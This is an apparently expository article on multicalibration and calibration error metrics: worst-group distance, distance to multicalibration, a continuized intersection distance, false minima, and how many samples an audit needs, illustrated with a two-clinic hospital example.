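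In larger populations where each label is certain, group averages are ratios of whole numbers, and these are often equal. Suppose the clinics share some patients and each has 100 others, and a fair coin has already decided whether each patient returns. The two clinics' averages are equal if as many returning patients attend only A as only B, which happens about 5.6% of the time. A single prediction for everybody can then be multicalibrated. The 5.6% counts only one way of dividing the patients, and others can also produce ties.

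### When an auditor could settle the case

The audit is also easier if the auditor knows that every true probability is 0 or 1, because one record of each kind of patient then reveals the whole ground truth. With three equally common kinds, 11 random records include all of them more than 95% of the time. If the auditor also knows that the three shares are exactly equal, they can calculate dMC. The values near the tie no longer matter, because the auditor already knows enough to rule them out.

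A complete record can put an auditor in this position. The forecasts that Dwork, Hays and colleagues study are an example, since each day's outcome is known afterwards and each day counts equally. Their strong distance describes a finished sequence, so the auditor has no unseen probability to estimate. Likewise, a hospital that had a label for every one of last year's patients could calculate dMC for them by treating each patient's outcome as the truth. The result would describe only those patients and would not be an estimate for the wider population they came from.

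When the auditor has only a sample, the shares are uncertain too. If the labels stay at (1, 0, 1) but the share of patients who attend only A is 1/3 + β and the share who attend only B is 1/3 − β, the average is above 0.5 among clinic A's patients and below 0.5 among clinic B's. The two averages are no longer tied, and the ground truth is the only multicalibrated predictor. For any β above 0, dMC therefore jumps from 0 to 0.5, even though the distribution moves by only β in total variation and the true probabilities don't change.

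For β = 0.001, the auditor would need at least 550,000 records to detect the difference in shares, and the number again grows without limit as β shrinks. Labels do not help, because the auditor already knows them all. This jump occurs when the marginal changes, so a requirement that holds the marginal fixed would not detect it.

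## Does a continuous metric show how far a predictor is from correct?

A continuous metric does not necessarily show how far a predictor is from correct. For example, a metric that is zero for every predictor has a Lipschitz constant of 0 in the ground truth, and an auditor can measure it without collecting any data, but it is worthless. We therefore also need a requirement that ties the metric's value to how wrong the predictor is.

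A Lipschitz bound in the predictor prevents a complete metric from assigning a large error to a small fault. But a metric that is always zero also satisfies this bound, so tying the error to the predictor's distance from correct also requires a lower bound that grows with that distance.

### Two versions of soundness

Błasiok and colleagues call a calibration measure *sound* if it is positive for every miscalibrated predictor. It is *robustly sound* if there are positive constants b and s such that, for every predictor and every true distribution,

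M(f, p*) ≥ b · dCE(f, p*)ˢ.

Expected calibration error (ECE) meets this condition with b = s = 1, because it is never smaller than dCE. Smooth calibration error (smCE) meets it with s = 2. Błasiok and colleagues prove bounds that imply smCE is at least dCE²/32, so a predictor with an smCE of 0.0002 is within 0.08 of a calibrated one. Binned ECE is not sound, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin.

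Derhake and colleagues want a multicalibration metric to measure how much a predictor would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Formally, they require every local minimum of the metric, as the predictor f varies, to be a global minimum. A local minimum is a predictor that no sufficiently small change can improve. We can call a local minimum that is not global a *false minimum*. An algorithm that lowers the metric in small steps would stop there, and the flawed predictor would look impossible to improve.

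Derhake and colleagues describe the requirement that a metric have no false minima as a form of soundness, but it neither implies robust soundness nor follows from it. A metric that is always zero has no false minima, because every predictor is a global minimum, but it isn't robustly sound. A metric that zigzags between dCE/2 and dCE as dCE grows is robustly sound but has false minima. So we also have to require that the metric be zero only for predictors that meet the ideal. The worst-group distance (wdMC) and the distance to multicalibration (dMC) both meet this condition, since each is zero exactly when the predictor is multicalibrated.

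### A false minimum with two clinics

The worst-group distance is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth, but it has false minima. We can find one in the hospital with two clinics by setting α to 0.12. The table compares the original model with an adjusted one.

| | Original model | Adjusted model | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both clinics | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
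| Clinic B only | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Worst-group distance | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Distance to multicalibration | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 |

The average return rate is 0.50 among clinic A's patients and 0.56 among clinic B's. For clinic A, the calibrated predictor nearest to the adjusted model predicts 0.50 for every patient. The two predictors differ by 0.03 on patients who attend both clinics, who are a third of the population, so the weighted distance is 0.01. For clinic B, the nearest calibrated predictor predicts 0.56 for every patient, and the weighted distance is again 0.01.

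No small change to the predictions reduces the error. Raising the prediction for patients who attend both clinics reduces clinic B's error and increases clinic A's by the same amount, and lowering it does the opposite. The other two predictions already match their clinics' averages, so changing them only adds error.

A predictor can score below 0.01 only if its predictions for at least one clinic approach that clinic's other calibrated predictor, which is the ground truth. Its prediction for the patients the two clinics share must then be close to 0.20, far from either clinic's average, so its predictions for the other clinic must approach the ground truth too. Every predictor that scores below 0.01 is therefore within 0.02 of the ground truth and more than 0.31 away from the adjusted model. A few small random changes to the adjusted model would not escape this false minimum, because the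 adjusted model has the lowest score of any predictor within 0.31 of it.

Derhake and colleagues prove the general result. For any sufficiently small ε, there is a distribution with two groups and a predictor at a local minimum whose wdMC is at most ε, while every predictor with at most half that error is away from it by a constant that doesn't shrink with ε. Our example behaves the same way as α shrinks, because the corresponding adjusted model has a wdMC of α/12 and every predictor with a lower wdMC is more than 0.3 away. A wdMC of 0.0001 is therefore no better evidence than 0.01 that a predictor is close to correct.

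We can see why by treating each predictor for this hospital as a point in a cube, with one coordinate for each kind of patient. The predictors calibrated on clinic A form two parallel lines, since the prediction for patients who attend only clinic B is free to vary. The predictors calibrated on clinic B form two more lines, in a different direction. One of clinic A's lines passes very close to one of clinic B's without touching it, and the adjusted model sits in the middle of the gap. A line for A meets a line for B only at the ground truth, on the other side of the cube.

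Weighting groups by their size does not cause the problem. The two clinics are equally large, so the unweighted maximum has the same false minimum.

The nearest multicalibrated predictor is calibrated on every group, so no group's weighted distance can exceed dMC. A model with a worst-group distance (wdMC) of 0.2 is therefore at least 0.2 away from multicalibration. But a low wdMC does not show that a model is close to multicalibration, because dMC can stay above 0.3 as wdMC tends to 0. For this reason, wdMC is not robustly sound relative to dMC for any constants b and s.

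The better grade for the adjusted model, 0.01 or 0.33, depends on what the auditor wants to know. A regulator who only needs each clinic's predictions to be about right on average can accept 0.01, but a developer who has promised an exactly multicalibrated model needs to know about the 0.33.

### Why the distance to multicalibration has no false minima

Suppose f is not multicalibrated, and let g be the nearest multicalibrated predictor, at distance d. Move a fraction t of the way from f to g:

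f_t = (1 − t) · f + t · g.

The predictions stay between 0 and 1, so f_t is a valid predictor. Its distance to g is (1 − t) · d, and its distance to the nearest multicalibrated predictor can't be larger than that. Hence

dMC(f_t) ≤ (1 − t) · d < dMC(f).

Since t can be as small as we like, some arbitrarily small change always improves f, and f is not a local minimum.

The proof does not rely on multicalibration. As Derhake and colleagues point out, the result holds for the distance to any set, so it also applies to dCE. But the worst-group distance, wdMC, is the maximum of the distances to several sets, and moving towards one group's set can mean moving away from another's. On the straight line from the adjusted model to the ground truth, dMC falls steadily from 0.33 to 0, while wdMC first climbs from 0.01 to 0.12.

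The distance to multicalibration (dMC) therefore has the property that wdMC lacks, although it is discontinuous in the ground truth. It is also hard to minimize in practice, because the direction of improvement depends on the unknown ground truth. Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps the worst-group version low for a daily forecaster, but in their coin-toss example no forecaster can keep the strong version low. Derhake and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training may also be unable to achieve a low dMC.

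### A metric with no false minima can still mislead

Multiaccuracy concerns only group averages. Its worst-group metric, the *worst-group bias*, is the largest gap between a group's average prediction and its true rate, with each gap weighted by the group's share of the population. Each gap is the absolute value of a linear function of the predictions, so the maximum is convex and therefore has no false minima. The worst-group bias is also 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth and is zero exactly when the predictor is multiaccurate, so it meets every requirement so far.

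Derhake and colleagues prove that a predictor with low bias can still be far from every multiaccurate predictor. With k groups, a predictor can have a bias of ε and be at a distance of order ε · dᵏ from every predictor with a bias of at most ε/6, where d is the square root of the golden ratio, about 1.27. For 20 groups, dᵏ is about 123.

Their construction relies on the Fibonacci recurrence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A chain of patients shows how the recurrence can arise. Suppose a hospital has 20 equally common kinds of patient, a1 to a10 and b1 to b10, and its model predicts 0.5 for everybody. There are 20 groups:

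- a1 alone
- each a together with the b of the same number (ten groups)
- a2 with b1
- each a from a3 onwards, with the two b's before it (eight groups)

The model has the right average in every group except the first, where the true rate is 0.508. That group is 5% of the population, so the worst-group bias is 0.0004.

To remove the bias, we have to raise the prediction for a1 by 0.008. To keep the average of a1 and b1 correct, we then have to lower b1 by 0.008, which requires raising a2 by 0.008 and lowering b2 by 0.008. We raise a3 by 0.016 to offset the decreases in both b1 and b2. The next changes are 0.024, 0.040 and 0.064, and by the end of the chain a10 has to rise by 0.44. The only multiaccurate predictor is the ground truth, at a distance of 0.114 from the model, which is 286 times the bias. Cutting the bias to a sixth takes a smaller change, but still at least 45 times the original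 bias.

Moving a predictor straight towards the ground truth lowers the bias the whole way, but only by 1/286 of the distance moved. The absence of false minima guarantees that some small change will help, but the total change needed may still be large. This metric meets both of Derhake and colleagues' formal requirements, but it doesn't show how much a predictor must change, which was their original aim.

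Robust soundness comes closer to showing how far a predictor is from correct, provided we look at the constants. For a fixed marginal and list of groups, Hoffman's bound, a standard result about approximate solutions to linear constraints, implies that the distance to the nearest multiaccurate predictor is at most a constant times the worst-group bias. In the chain, this constant is at least 286, and it grows exponentially with the chain's length. For multicalibration, no such constant exists, even with two groups.

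Directly measuring the distance to multiaccuracy avoids the problem. Derhake and colleagues give a linear program that computes this distance exactly from the true rate in each group.

### What existing algorithms promise

Since 2017, researchers have had algorithms that reduce worst-group calibration error as low as desired, given enough data. If wdMC has false minima, why don't these algorithms get stuck in them?

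The algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* looks for a group, and a prediction v within it, where the true average differs from v, then corrects all of those predictions at once rather than taking small downhill steps on wdMC. Each exact correction lowers the model's squared error by the share of patients it affects times the square of the gap. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to stop. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) uses this argument to show that a similar algorithm needs at most 4/τ² rounds to bring the average squared gap, weighted by the share of patients affected, below τ in every group. For τ = 0.01, that is at most 40,000 rounds, after which every group's weighted ECE is below 0.1.

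An idealized version of the algorithm uses the true averages and does not round its predictions. It starts from the original model, which predicts 0.50 for everyone. Clinic B's average is 0.56, so the algorithm raises the predictions for all of clinic B's patients to 0.56. Clinic A's patients now have two different predictions: 0.50 for those who attend only A, whose true rate is 0.80, and 0.56 for those who attend both clinics, whose true rate is 0.20. This correction raises the weighted worst-group ECE from 0.04 to 0.22. Three more corrections take the model to the ground truth.

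The average squared distance from the truth falls at every step, from 0.119 to 0.116, 0.073, 0.043 and finally 0. The algorithm gets past the false minimum because it lowers squared error, even while the worst-group error rises. But to remove an error of 0.04, it has to change the predictions by 0.34 on average. Derhake and colleagues point out in their reply to the objection that guarantees for these algorithms don't limit how much the predictor may have to change.

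More recent guarantees leave the same gap. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder et al., 2026) analyzes a method that repeatedly fits decision trees or other simple models to the remaining errors, using the current prediction as an extra input. If the fitting is accurate enough, the smallest change between successive rounds and the multicalibration error on the training data both shrink at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. However, the theorem bounds the sum of the squared changes, so the total distance the predictor moves could still grow like √T. The bound also depends on the starting loss, which can be large even when the starting multicalibration error is tiny.

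Squared error is an exception when the simple models respond smoothly to the current prediction. Under further conditions, Haimovich and colleagues prove that each change is at most a fixed fraction κ of the one before. The total change is then at most the first change divided by 1 − κ, or ten times the first change if κ is 0.9. They acknowledge that their smoothness assumptions fit poorly with trees that split at a sharp threshold. A split of this kind, between 0.50 and 0.56, exposed the large errors in clinic A.

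*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that if its algorithm changes a model's predictions substantially, the model becomes more accurate, as happened here. But the hospital would in effect have a new model to approve, and it could not have predicted this from a worst-group distance of 0.04.

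## Can one multicalibration metric be both continuous and sound?

A multicalibration metric can be both continuous and sound, but only if it gives a positive error to some predictors that are exactly multicalibrated on the stated groups. The worst-group distance (wdMC) is Lipschitz in the ground truth but has false minima. The distance to multicalibration (dMC) has no false minima but is discontinuous in the ground truth. Derhake and colleagues remove the discontinuities from dMC and prove that the resulting metric measures calibration on every intersection of the groups as well as on the groups themselves.

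### Removing the jumps

The *continuized distance* from a predictor f to multicalibration is

lim (ε → 0) of sup { dMC(f, p) : ℓ1(p, p*) ≤ ε }.

Here "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. With the predictor and the marginal fixed, we take the supremum of dMC over every ground truth p within ε of the true one, then let ε shrink to zero. The limit exists because a smaller neighbourhood can't have a higher supremum.

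In the example with two clinics, the model predicts 0.5 for everybody, and dMC is 0 at α = 0 but 0.3 + α/3 for every α above 0. Every neighbourhood of the ground truth at α = 0 therefore contains other ground truths where dMC is above 0.3. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the supremum of dMC over it tends to 0.3, so the continuized distance at α = 0 is 0.3.

Taking the highest nearby value makes sense because dMC can only jump down. In a sequence of ground truths that converges to p*, each ground truth has a multicalibrated predictor nearest to f. Each predictor divides the inputs into sets that share a prediction. Only finitely many divisions are possible, so at least one occurs infinitely often. Along that part of the sequence, the predictions are averages of the ground truth over the same sets, so they converge because the ground truths do. Two sets may end up with the same prediction in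 the limit, but merging them keeps the predictor calibrated. The limit is therefore multicalibrated under p*, and dMC at p* can't be higher than the values the sequence approaches.

A function with this property is *lower semicontinuous*. This property alone does not guarantee that taking nearby suprema will remove every jump. For example, a function that is 0 up to and including p = 0.5 and 1 beyond it is lower semicontinuous, but the procedure only changes its value at 0.5 from 0 to 1, so the jump remains. The procedure works for dMC because dMC equals a continuous metric at almost every ground truth and drops below it only at ties.

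### Intersections and cells

That continuous metric is the *intersection distance*, which Derhake and colleagues define as dMC on a list that also includes every intersection of the original groups. For the two clinics, this adds the group of patients who attend both. The proof assumes that every input belongs to at least one group.

We can replace the longer list with groups that don't overlap. Two patients are in the same *cell* if they belong to exactly the same groups. The hospital's three cells are the patients of clinic A only, of both clinics, and of clinic B only. A predictor is calibrated on all the intersections exactly when it is calibrated on all the cells.

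To prove this, write the calibration condition for a group S and a prediction v as

E[1(x in S) · 1(f(x) = v) · (p*(x) − v)] = 0.

The left side adds up over groups that don't overlap. Every intersection is a union of cells, so a predictor that is calibrated on the cells is also calibrated on the intersections. Conversely, if a predictor is calibrated on the intersections, the left side for patients of A only is zero, because it equals the left side for all of A's patients minus the left side for patients of both clinics, and both of those are zero. With a third clinic, C, the left side for patients of A only is the value for A, minus the values for A-and-B and A-and-C, plus the value for all three.

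The same addition works for any union of cells, such as the patients who attend exactly one clinic or the whole population. A predictor that is calibrated on the cells is therefore calibrated on all patients together. Multicalibration on overlapping groups does not ensure this.

Because cells don't overlap, we can find the nearest calibrated predictor in each cell separately, without affecting the others. The intersection distance is therefore a weighted sum of distances to calibration (dCE),

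Σ P(S) · dCE(f, p* within S), over all cells S.

Distance to calibration is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth, so each term changes by at most the part of the ℓ1 change that falls inside its cell. These parts add up to the whole change, so the sum is also 1-Lipschitz.

The intersection distance does not jump when the marginal changes either. Qiao's bound for dCE, with a constant of 5 or the sharper 3, also applies here because the set of divisions that never mix patients from different cells is the same for every distribution. For example, when the true probabilities in the three cells are 1, 0 and 1, a slight change in the cells' sizes can move dMC from 0 to 0.5, but the intersection distance stays at 0.5. The intersection distance is therefore auditable on a finite set of inputs, although the number of cells, and so the number of records needed, can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

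### Why the two distances are equal

The remaining step is to show that dMC equals the intersection distance whenever p* has no ties. Suppose g is multicalibrated, and let L be the set of inputs that get the prediction v. In every group that contains some of L, the average of p* over that part of L is v. If two groups contain different parts of L, the two averages can be equal only if p* satisfies an exact equation, which is a tie. Without ties, then, every group that contains some of L contains the same part of it. The groups together cover all the inputs, so that part is the whole of L. L therefore lies inside a single cell. This is true for every prediction v, so g is calibrated on every cell.

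At every ground truth within ε of p*, dMC is at most the intersection distance, because a longer list of groups leaves fewer multicalibrated predictors. The intersection distance is at most ε above its value at p*. Since the ground truths with ties have no volume, the neighbourhood also contains some without ties, where dMC equals the intersection distance and so is at most ε below that distance's value at p*. The supremum of dMC over the neighbourhood is therefore within ε of the intersection distance at p*, and it converges to that distance as ε shrinks to zero.

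The equality gives the continuized distance both of the properties that Derhake and colleagues require. The distance is 1-Lipschitz in p* because it equals a weighted sum over cells, and it has no false minima because it is also the distance to a set of predictors. The equality also makes the metric usable, since the original definition involves dMC at every ground truth near an unknown one, whereas computing the sum requires only the distance to calibration in each cell.

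In the two-clinic example, each cell contains one kind of patient, so the continuized distance equals the distance from the model to the ground truth. Derhake and colleagues show that the two distances can differ when a cell contains more than one kind. Suppose half the patients in each cell have a true probability 0.1 above the cell's average and the other half 0.1 below it. A model that predicts each cell's average is off by 0.1 for every patient, but its continuized distance is 0.

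### The three metrics compared

The table gives the errors of the model that predicts 0.5 for everybody.

| Metric | α = 0 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.1 | Lipschitz in p* | No false minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group distance | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.033 | Yes | No |
| Distance to multicalibration | 0 | 0.3003 | 0.333 | No | Yes |
| Continuized distance | 0.3 | 0.3003 | 0.333 | Yes | Yes |

At α = 0.1, the average return rate at clinic B is 0.55. The model's predictions there are 0.05 too low on average, and the clinic has two thirds of the patients, so wdMC is 0.033. The predictions for the three cells are off by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other two metrics both equal the average of these errors, 0.333.

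Derhake and colleagues prove that the same order holds for every predictor, distribution and list of groups that covers the inputs:

wdMC ≤ dMC ≤ continuized distance = intersection distance.

The second inequality follows from the definition, because p* belongs to every neighbourhood of p*. The continuized distance is therefore robustly sound relative to dMC, with both constants equal to 1. If the continuized distance is 0.02, an exactly multicalibrated predictor exists within 0.02 of the model. No positive value of wdMC gives such a guarantee.

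The continuized distance is also the smallest metric that is continuous in p* and never below dMC. In the two-clinic example, any such metric is more than 0.3 at every α above 0, so by continuity it is at least 0.3 at α = 0. The same reasoning applies at any other tie.

### The loss of completeness

At α = 0, the model is exactly calibrated on both groups the auditor listed, yet its continuized distance is 0.3. So the metric isn't complete for the original list, although it is complete for the longer list of groups, since a predictor calibrated on every cell gets 0.

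Suppose a metric M is L-Lipschitz in the ground truth, continuous in the predictor, and zero exactly for the predictors that are multicalibrated on the two clinics. At α = 0, there are two such predictors, the constant 0.5 and the ground truth, and they are 0.3 apart. M is therefore 0 at the constant and at least some positive number m at every predictor exactly 0.1 away from the constant.

Raising α slightly moves the ground truth by α/3, so no value of M changes by more than Lα/3. If α is small enough to keep that change below m/2, the constant still has a lower error than every predictor 0.1 away from it, so M must have a local minimum less than 0.1 from the constant. But the ground truth is now the only multicalibrated predictor, and it is more than 0.3 from the constant, so this local minimum is false.

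So no such metric satisfies both of Derhake and colleagues' requirements. A metric that is not complete for the listed groups, such as the continuized distance, can have the other two properties.

### Is the stricter standard fairer?

Suppose the listed groups are women, men, older patients and younger patients, and the four combinations of sex and age are equally common. The true return rate is 20% for older women and younger men, and 80% for younger women and older men. A model that predicts 50% for everybody is exactly calibrated on all four groups. But it predicts two and a half times an older woman's true risk, and if the hospital uses it to allocate follow-up visits, a younger woman gets no priority over an older woman despite having four times the risk. The continuized distance is 0.3, while wdMC and dMC are both 0.

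Kearns and colleagues call this kind of pattern "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair on each attribute separately but is unfair to people with particular combinations of attributes. Derhake and colleagues describe measuring fairness for these intersections as important and difficult, and they regard their metric's link with intersections as a useful by-product. Some regulators already want such measurements. New York City's rule for hiring tools, for instance, requires impact ratios for combinations of sex and race.

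However, a hospital that promised only to be calibrated in each clinic can reasonably object to an error of 0.3, because its model is exactly calibrated in each one. The objection gets stronger as the list of groups grows, because each new group can split every existing cell in two. Once every input has its own cell, only the ground truth has an error of 0, and the metric measures how accurately the model estimates each patient's risk. Adding groups can therefore impose a much higher standard than calibration without anyone explicitly choosing it.

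But the hospital would gain little from switching to dMC, because the switch would help only at an exact tie, which a sample can't establish. If the promise is about averages in each clinic, wdMC measures it better than the other two metrics.

The continuized distance weights each cell by its size, so it also gives small intersections little protection. Scoring the worst cell without weights would bring back the noise that Guy and colleagues found in unweighted scores. An auditor who cares about a particular small intersection therefore has to report its error separately.

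For groups such as sex, age and race, losing completeness seems desirable. People belong to several of these groups at once, and a model that is right on average about each group but wrong about most of its members has not treated them fairly. The stricter standard is harder to justify when the groups are administrative units and the hospital's obligation is to each unit. An auditor can report both wdMC and the continuized distance, since both are Lipschitz in the ground truth. In the example with sex and age, a wdMC of 0 and a continuized distance of 0.3 would show that the model is right on average for each listed group but wrong about the combinations.

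### Convicting without clearing

An auditor may need dMC itself, perhaps because a contract names it. No fixed sample size is enough to measure it, but a sample can provide a lower bound. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) studies quantities such as the number of peaks in an unknown density. Data can show with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a fourth may be too small to appear in the sample.

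Donoho explains the difference by semicontinuity and gives a general procedure for the bound that is possible. He first finds a neighbourhood of the sample's distribution that contains the true distribution with 95% probability, then reports the lowest value that the quantity takes in that neighbourhood. The true value is at least this high whenever the neighbourhood contains the true distribution.

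The procedure works for dMC because dMC is lower semicontinuous. As the sample grows, the neighbourhood shrinks around the true distribution, and the lowest value in it converges to the true dMC. Suppose the auditor knows the shares of the three kinds of patient in the two-clinic example, and α is 0.1. The bound stays near 0 until the sample rules out a tie between the return rates of 0.8 and 0.9. By the normal approximation, about 1,000 records are enough to do this 95% of the time, and the bound then rises to about 0.3. If α is 0.001, it takes about 12 million records.

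Computing dMC from the sample's return rates doesn't give a lower bound. At α = 0, the sample averages in the two clinics will almost never be exactly equal, so the computed value will nearly always be about 0.3 when the true dMC is 0. In this example, this plug-in estimate in effect estimates the continuized distance.

An upper bound on dMC has the same difficulty at a tie. Let U be a number computed from m records that is at least as large as dMC with 95% probability, whatever the true distribution. For every α above 0, dMC is above 0.3, so U must be above 0.3 at least 95% of the time. Samples of m records at α and at 0 differ by at most mα/3 in total variation. If the true value of α is 0, U is therefore above 0.3 with probability at least

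0.95 − mα/3.

This holds for every positive α, however small, so a valid upper bound will be above 0.3 at least 95% of the time, even though the true dMC is 0. A larger sample doesn't help.

The argument works for any predictor and ground truth, because there is always a nearby ground truth whose dMC is close to the continuized distance or above it. Any valid upper bound on dMC is therefore also a valid upper bound on the continuized distance, with the same confidence. An auditor who wants to bound dMC from above may as well bound the continuized distance directly. The auditor can clear the model if that distance is low but not if it is high, even when dMC is 0.

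Near a tie, then, an audit of dMC can show that a predictor is far from multicalibrated, but never that it is close. If α is slightly above 0, a large enough sample will prove that the predictor is far from multicalibrated. If α is exactly 0, the predictor is multicalibrated, but the auditor can never rule out a distance of 0.3. A two-sided 95% confidence interval for dMC would then have to include both 0 and 0.3 at least 90% of the time.

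Kim and Sen (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, give an example in which only the upper bound is possible. They use many noisy measurements of unknown effects to estimate the largest Gaussian (bell-shaped) component in the distribution of those effects. Distributions on finitely many values have no Gaussian component but can approximate any other distribution, so an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can reduce the component's size to 0. They show by the same total variation argument that a valid 95% lower bound on the size can be positive at most 5% of the time. For an upper bound, they use Donoho's procedure with the highest value in the neighbourhood instead of the lowest.

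Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, describe exactly which hypotheses an investigator can establish in this one-sided way. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for any limit on the chance of wrongly accepting it, some method stays within that limit at every sample size and, if the hypothesis is true, accepts it with a probability that tends to 1 as the sample grows. They prove that, under mild conditions, a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is an *open set*, meaning that if it is true of one distribution, it is also true of all sufficiently similar ones. In their example, data can refute the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair but can't verify it. Likewise, "dMC is above 0.2" is verifiable because dMC can't jump up to a high value at a single ground truth. "dMC is at most 0.2" isn't verifiable, because it is true at α = 0 and false at every α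 just above 0.

More is possible under a weaker standard. Devroye and Lugosi prove that it is possible to tell whether a density has a single peak, which appears to conflict with Donoho. But their procedure is allowed finitely many errors as the data accumulate, while Donoho's confidence statements must be reliable at every sample size. The same difference applies to the lower bound on dMC. If its confidence level rises slowly enough as the sample grows, the bound converges to the true dMC even at a tie, but the auditor never knows whether it is close yet.

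An auditor who wants to clear the model at α = 0 can choose a hypothesis that allows some tolerance. *Confirming the Null* (2024) argues that data can confirm that a parameter lies within a range. For the hospital, the auditor could confirm that each clinic's average return rate is within 0.01 of the model's prediction. That would put wdMC below 0.007, though the nearest multicalibrated predictor might still be 0.3 away.

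For the hospital, the auditor could confirm that the average return rate in each clinic is within 0.01 of the model's prediction. That would put wdMC below 0.007, though the nearest multicalibrated predictor might still be 0.3 away.

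## How many samples does a Lipschitz metric still need?

Auditing a Lipschitz metric can still require a very large number of samples, because the auditor first has to learn enough about the ground truth. If a hospital has millions of kinds of patient, a sample may contain no record of most of them. Smooth calibration error (smCE) avoids this problem, but distance to calibration (dCE) and the continuized distance do not.

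### Distance to calibration

On a finite set of inputs X, the plug-in estimate of dCE is accurate to within ε given on the order of |X|/ε² samples. Qiao proves that every method needs at least on the order of √|X|/ε samples, so no method can avoid a dependence on |X|.

The proof compares two hospitals that use the same model. The model predicts 1/3 for a quarter of patients and 2/3 for another quarter, and all of these patients have a true probability of 0.5. It predicts 1/2 for the other half, who are divided evenly among many kinds. In the *random* hospital, each of these kinds has a true probability of 0.5. In the *settled* hospital, a fair coin flip has already fixed each kind's outcome, so patients of about half the kinds always return and the others never do.

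Every patient in the random hospital has a true probability of 0.5, so the only calibrated predictor is the constant 0.5, and dCE is 1/12, or 0.083. The settled hospital has a closer calibrated predictor. Lowering the prediction to 1/3 for a quarter of the many kinds, chosen from those that never return, makes the average return rate among everyone with that prediction exactly 1/3. Raising it to 2/3 for another quarter, chosen from those that always return, makes the average return rate at that prediction 2/3. The remaining half of the kinds can keep a prediction of about 1/2. The average change is 1/24, or 0.042, half the distance in the random hospital.

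As in the earlier argument about expected calibration error (ECE), the labels in both hospitals look like fair coin tosses until the sample contains two records of the same kind. With n equally common kinds, a repeat becomes likely after roughly √n records, just as a shared birthday becomes more likely than not in a group of 23 people.

Qiao gets the factor of 1/ε by making the hospitals differ only in a share of the population proportional to ε. For a million inputs and an accuracy of 0.005, the lower bound is about 4,000 records, while the plug-in guarantee requires about 20 billion, even with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Qiao leaves this gap open and suggests that methods for estimating entropy from small samples might narrow it.

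### High estimates are more reliable than low ones

If a sample from the random hospital has no repeats among the many kinds, the plug-in estimate is about 0.042, half the true value, because it treats each observed label as certain. Large overestimates are much less likely. Qiao proves that a sample of order 1/ε³ is enough to keep the plug-in estimate from exceeding dCE by more than ε, however many inputs there are.

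The reason is that a nearby calibrated predictor remains nearly calibrated on the sample. Take the calibrated predictor nearest to f and merge its predictions until at most k different values remain, which moves it by at most 1/k. Each value now covers many records, so the average labels in the sample are close to the predictions, with a total expected error of at most ½√(k/m) for m records. The plug-in estimate therefore exceeds dCE on average by at most

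1/k + ½√(k/m).

The best k is of order m^(1/3), which makes the whole expression of order m^(−1/3). For a million records it is about 0.012.

The rate of 1/ε³ is the best possible for the plug-in estimate. Qiao considers k equally common inputs with true probabilities spaced evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a model that predicts all of them correctly. In a sample of k³ records, each input's average label is typically off by about 1/k, and the spacing between predictions is of the same order. Merging inputs therefore moves the predictions about as far as correcting them separately, and the estimate is of order 1/k although dCE is 0.

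So a high estimate is good evidence that a model's error is high, but a low estimate doesn't establish that the error is low. The distance to multicalibration has a similar problem near a tie. For dCE, however, a large enough sample can always confirm that a model's low error is low if the number of inputs is finite.

The hospital could make this cheaper by proposing a nearby calibrated predictor g itself. Since dCE is 1-Lipschitz in the predictor and never larger than ECE,

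dCE(f) ≤ ℓ1(f, g) + ECE(g).

If g makes about 1/ε different predictions, the auditor can estimate both terms to within ε from a sample of order 1/ε³. The merging argument guarantees that some g of this kind gives a bound within ε of dCE. The settled hospital might know from its own records which kinds of patient always return, and could use this to construct g. The auditor would need fresh records to check g, since the hospital could fit g to the labels in any sample it had already seen.

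### Computing the distance

Even an auditor who knows the whole distribution may be unable to compute dCE exactly. Qiao proves that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. This holds both when every label is certain but some inputs are more common than others, and when the inputs are equally common but the labels are uncertain.

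For certain labels, the proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose a model predicts 1/2 for some patients and slightly more for others. Qiao chooses the shares so that the model becomes calibrated with very little change to its predictions if we can move patients with a particular total share from the higher prediction to the lower one. If the kinds of patient differ in size, finding a set with exactly that total is a subset sum problem.

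If the inputs are equally common and the labels are certain, an algorithm can compute dCE exactly in a number of steps proportional to |X|⁴. In general, Qiao's approximation algorithm takes (|X|/ε)^(O(1/ε)) steps. This is polynomial in |X| for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows quickly as the auditor lowers ε to get a more accurate estimate.

### Why smooth calibration error is cheaper

Estimating smooth calibration error (smCE) to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records, whatever the number of inputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove this with *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random noise. The functions in smCE depend only on the prediction and can't change quickly, so they must give nearly the same weight to records with similar predictions, which leaves little room to fit chance patterns. Computing smCE on a sample is also manageable,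 because it takes a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of records.

smCE needs fewer samples than dCE but is a crude substitute for it. It is at most twice dCE and at least dCE²/32. If dCE is 0.001, smCE is at most 0.002, and if dCE is 0.4, smCE is at least 0.005, so an auditor can separate these two cases by measuring smCE. But if the larger distance were 0.2, the lower bound on smCE would be 0.00125, and the two ranges would overlap. More generally, Qiao notes that a sample of order 1/ε² is enough to distinguish a dCE of at most ε from one far above √ε. When the two distances are both of order ε, the bound of √|X|/ε applies again.

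### When the auditor can't see the inputs

A hospital might withhold patient records for privacy and give the auditor only prediction-label pairs. Błasiok and colleagues call this *prediction-only access* and prove that with it, no number of pairs is enough to approximate dCE better than quadratically. A sharper version of the measure can't help, because the pairs don't determine dCE.

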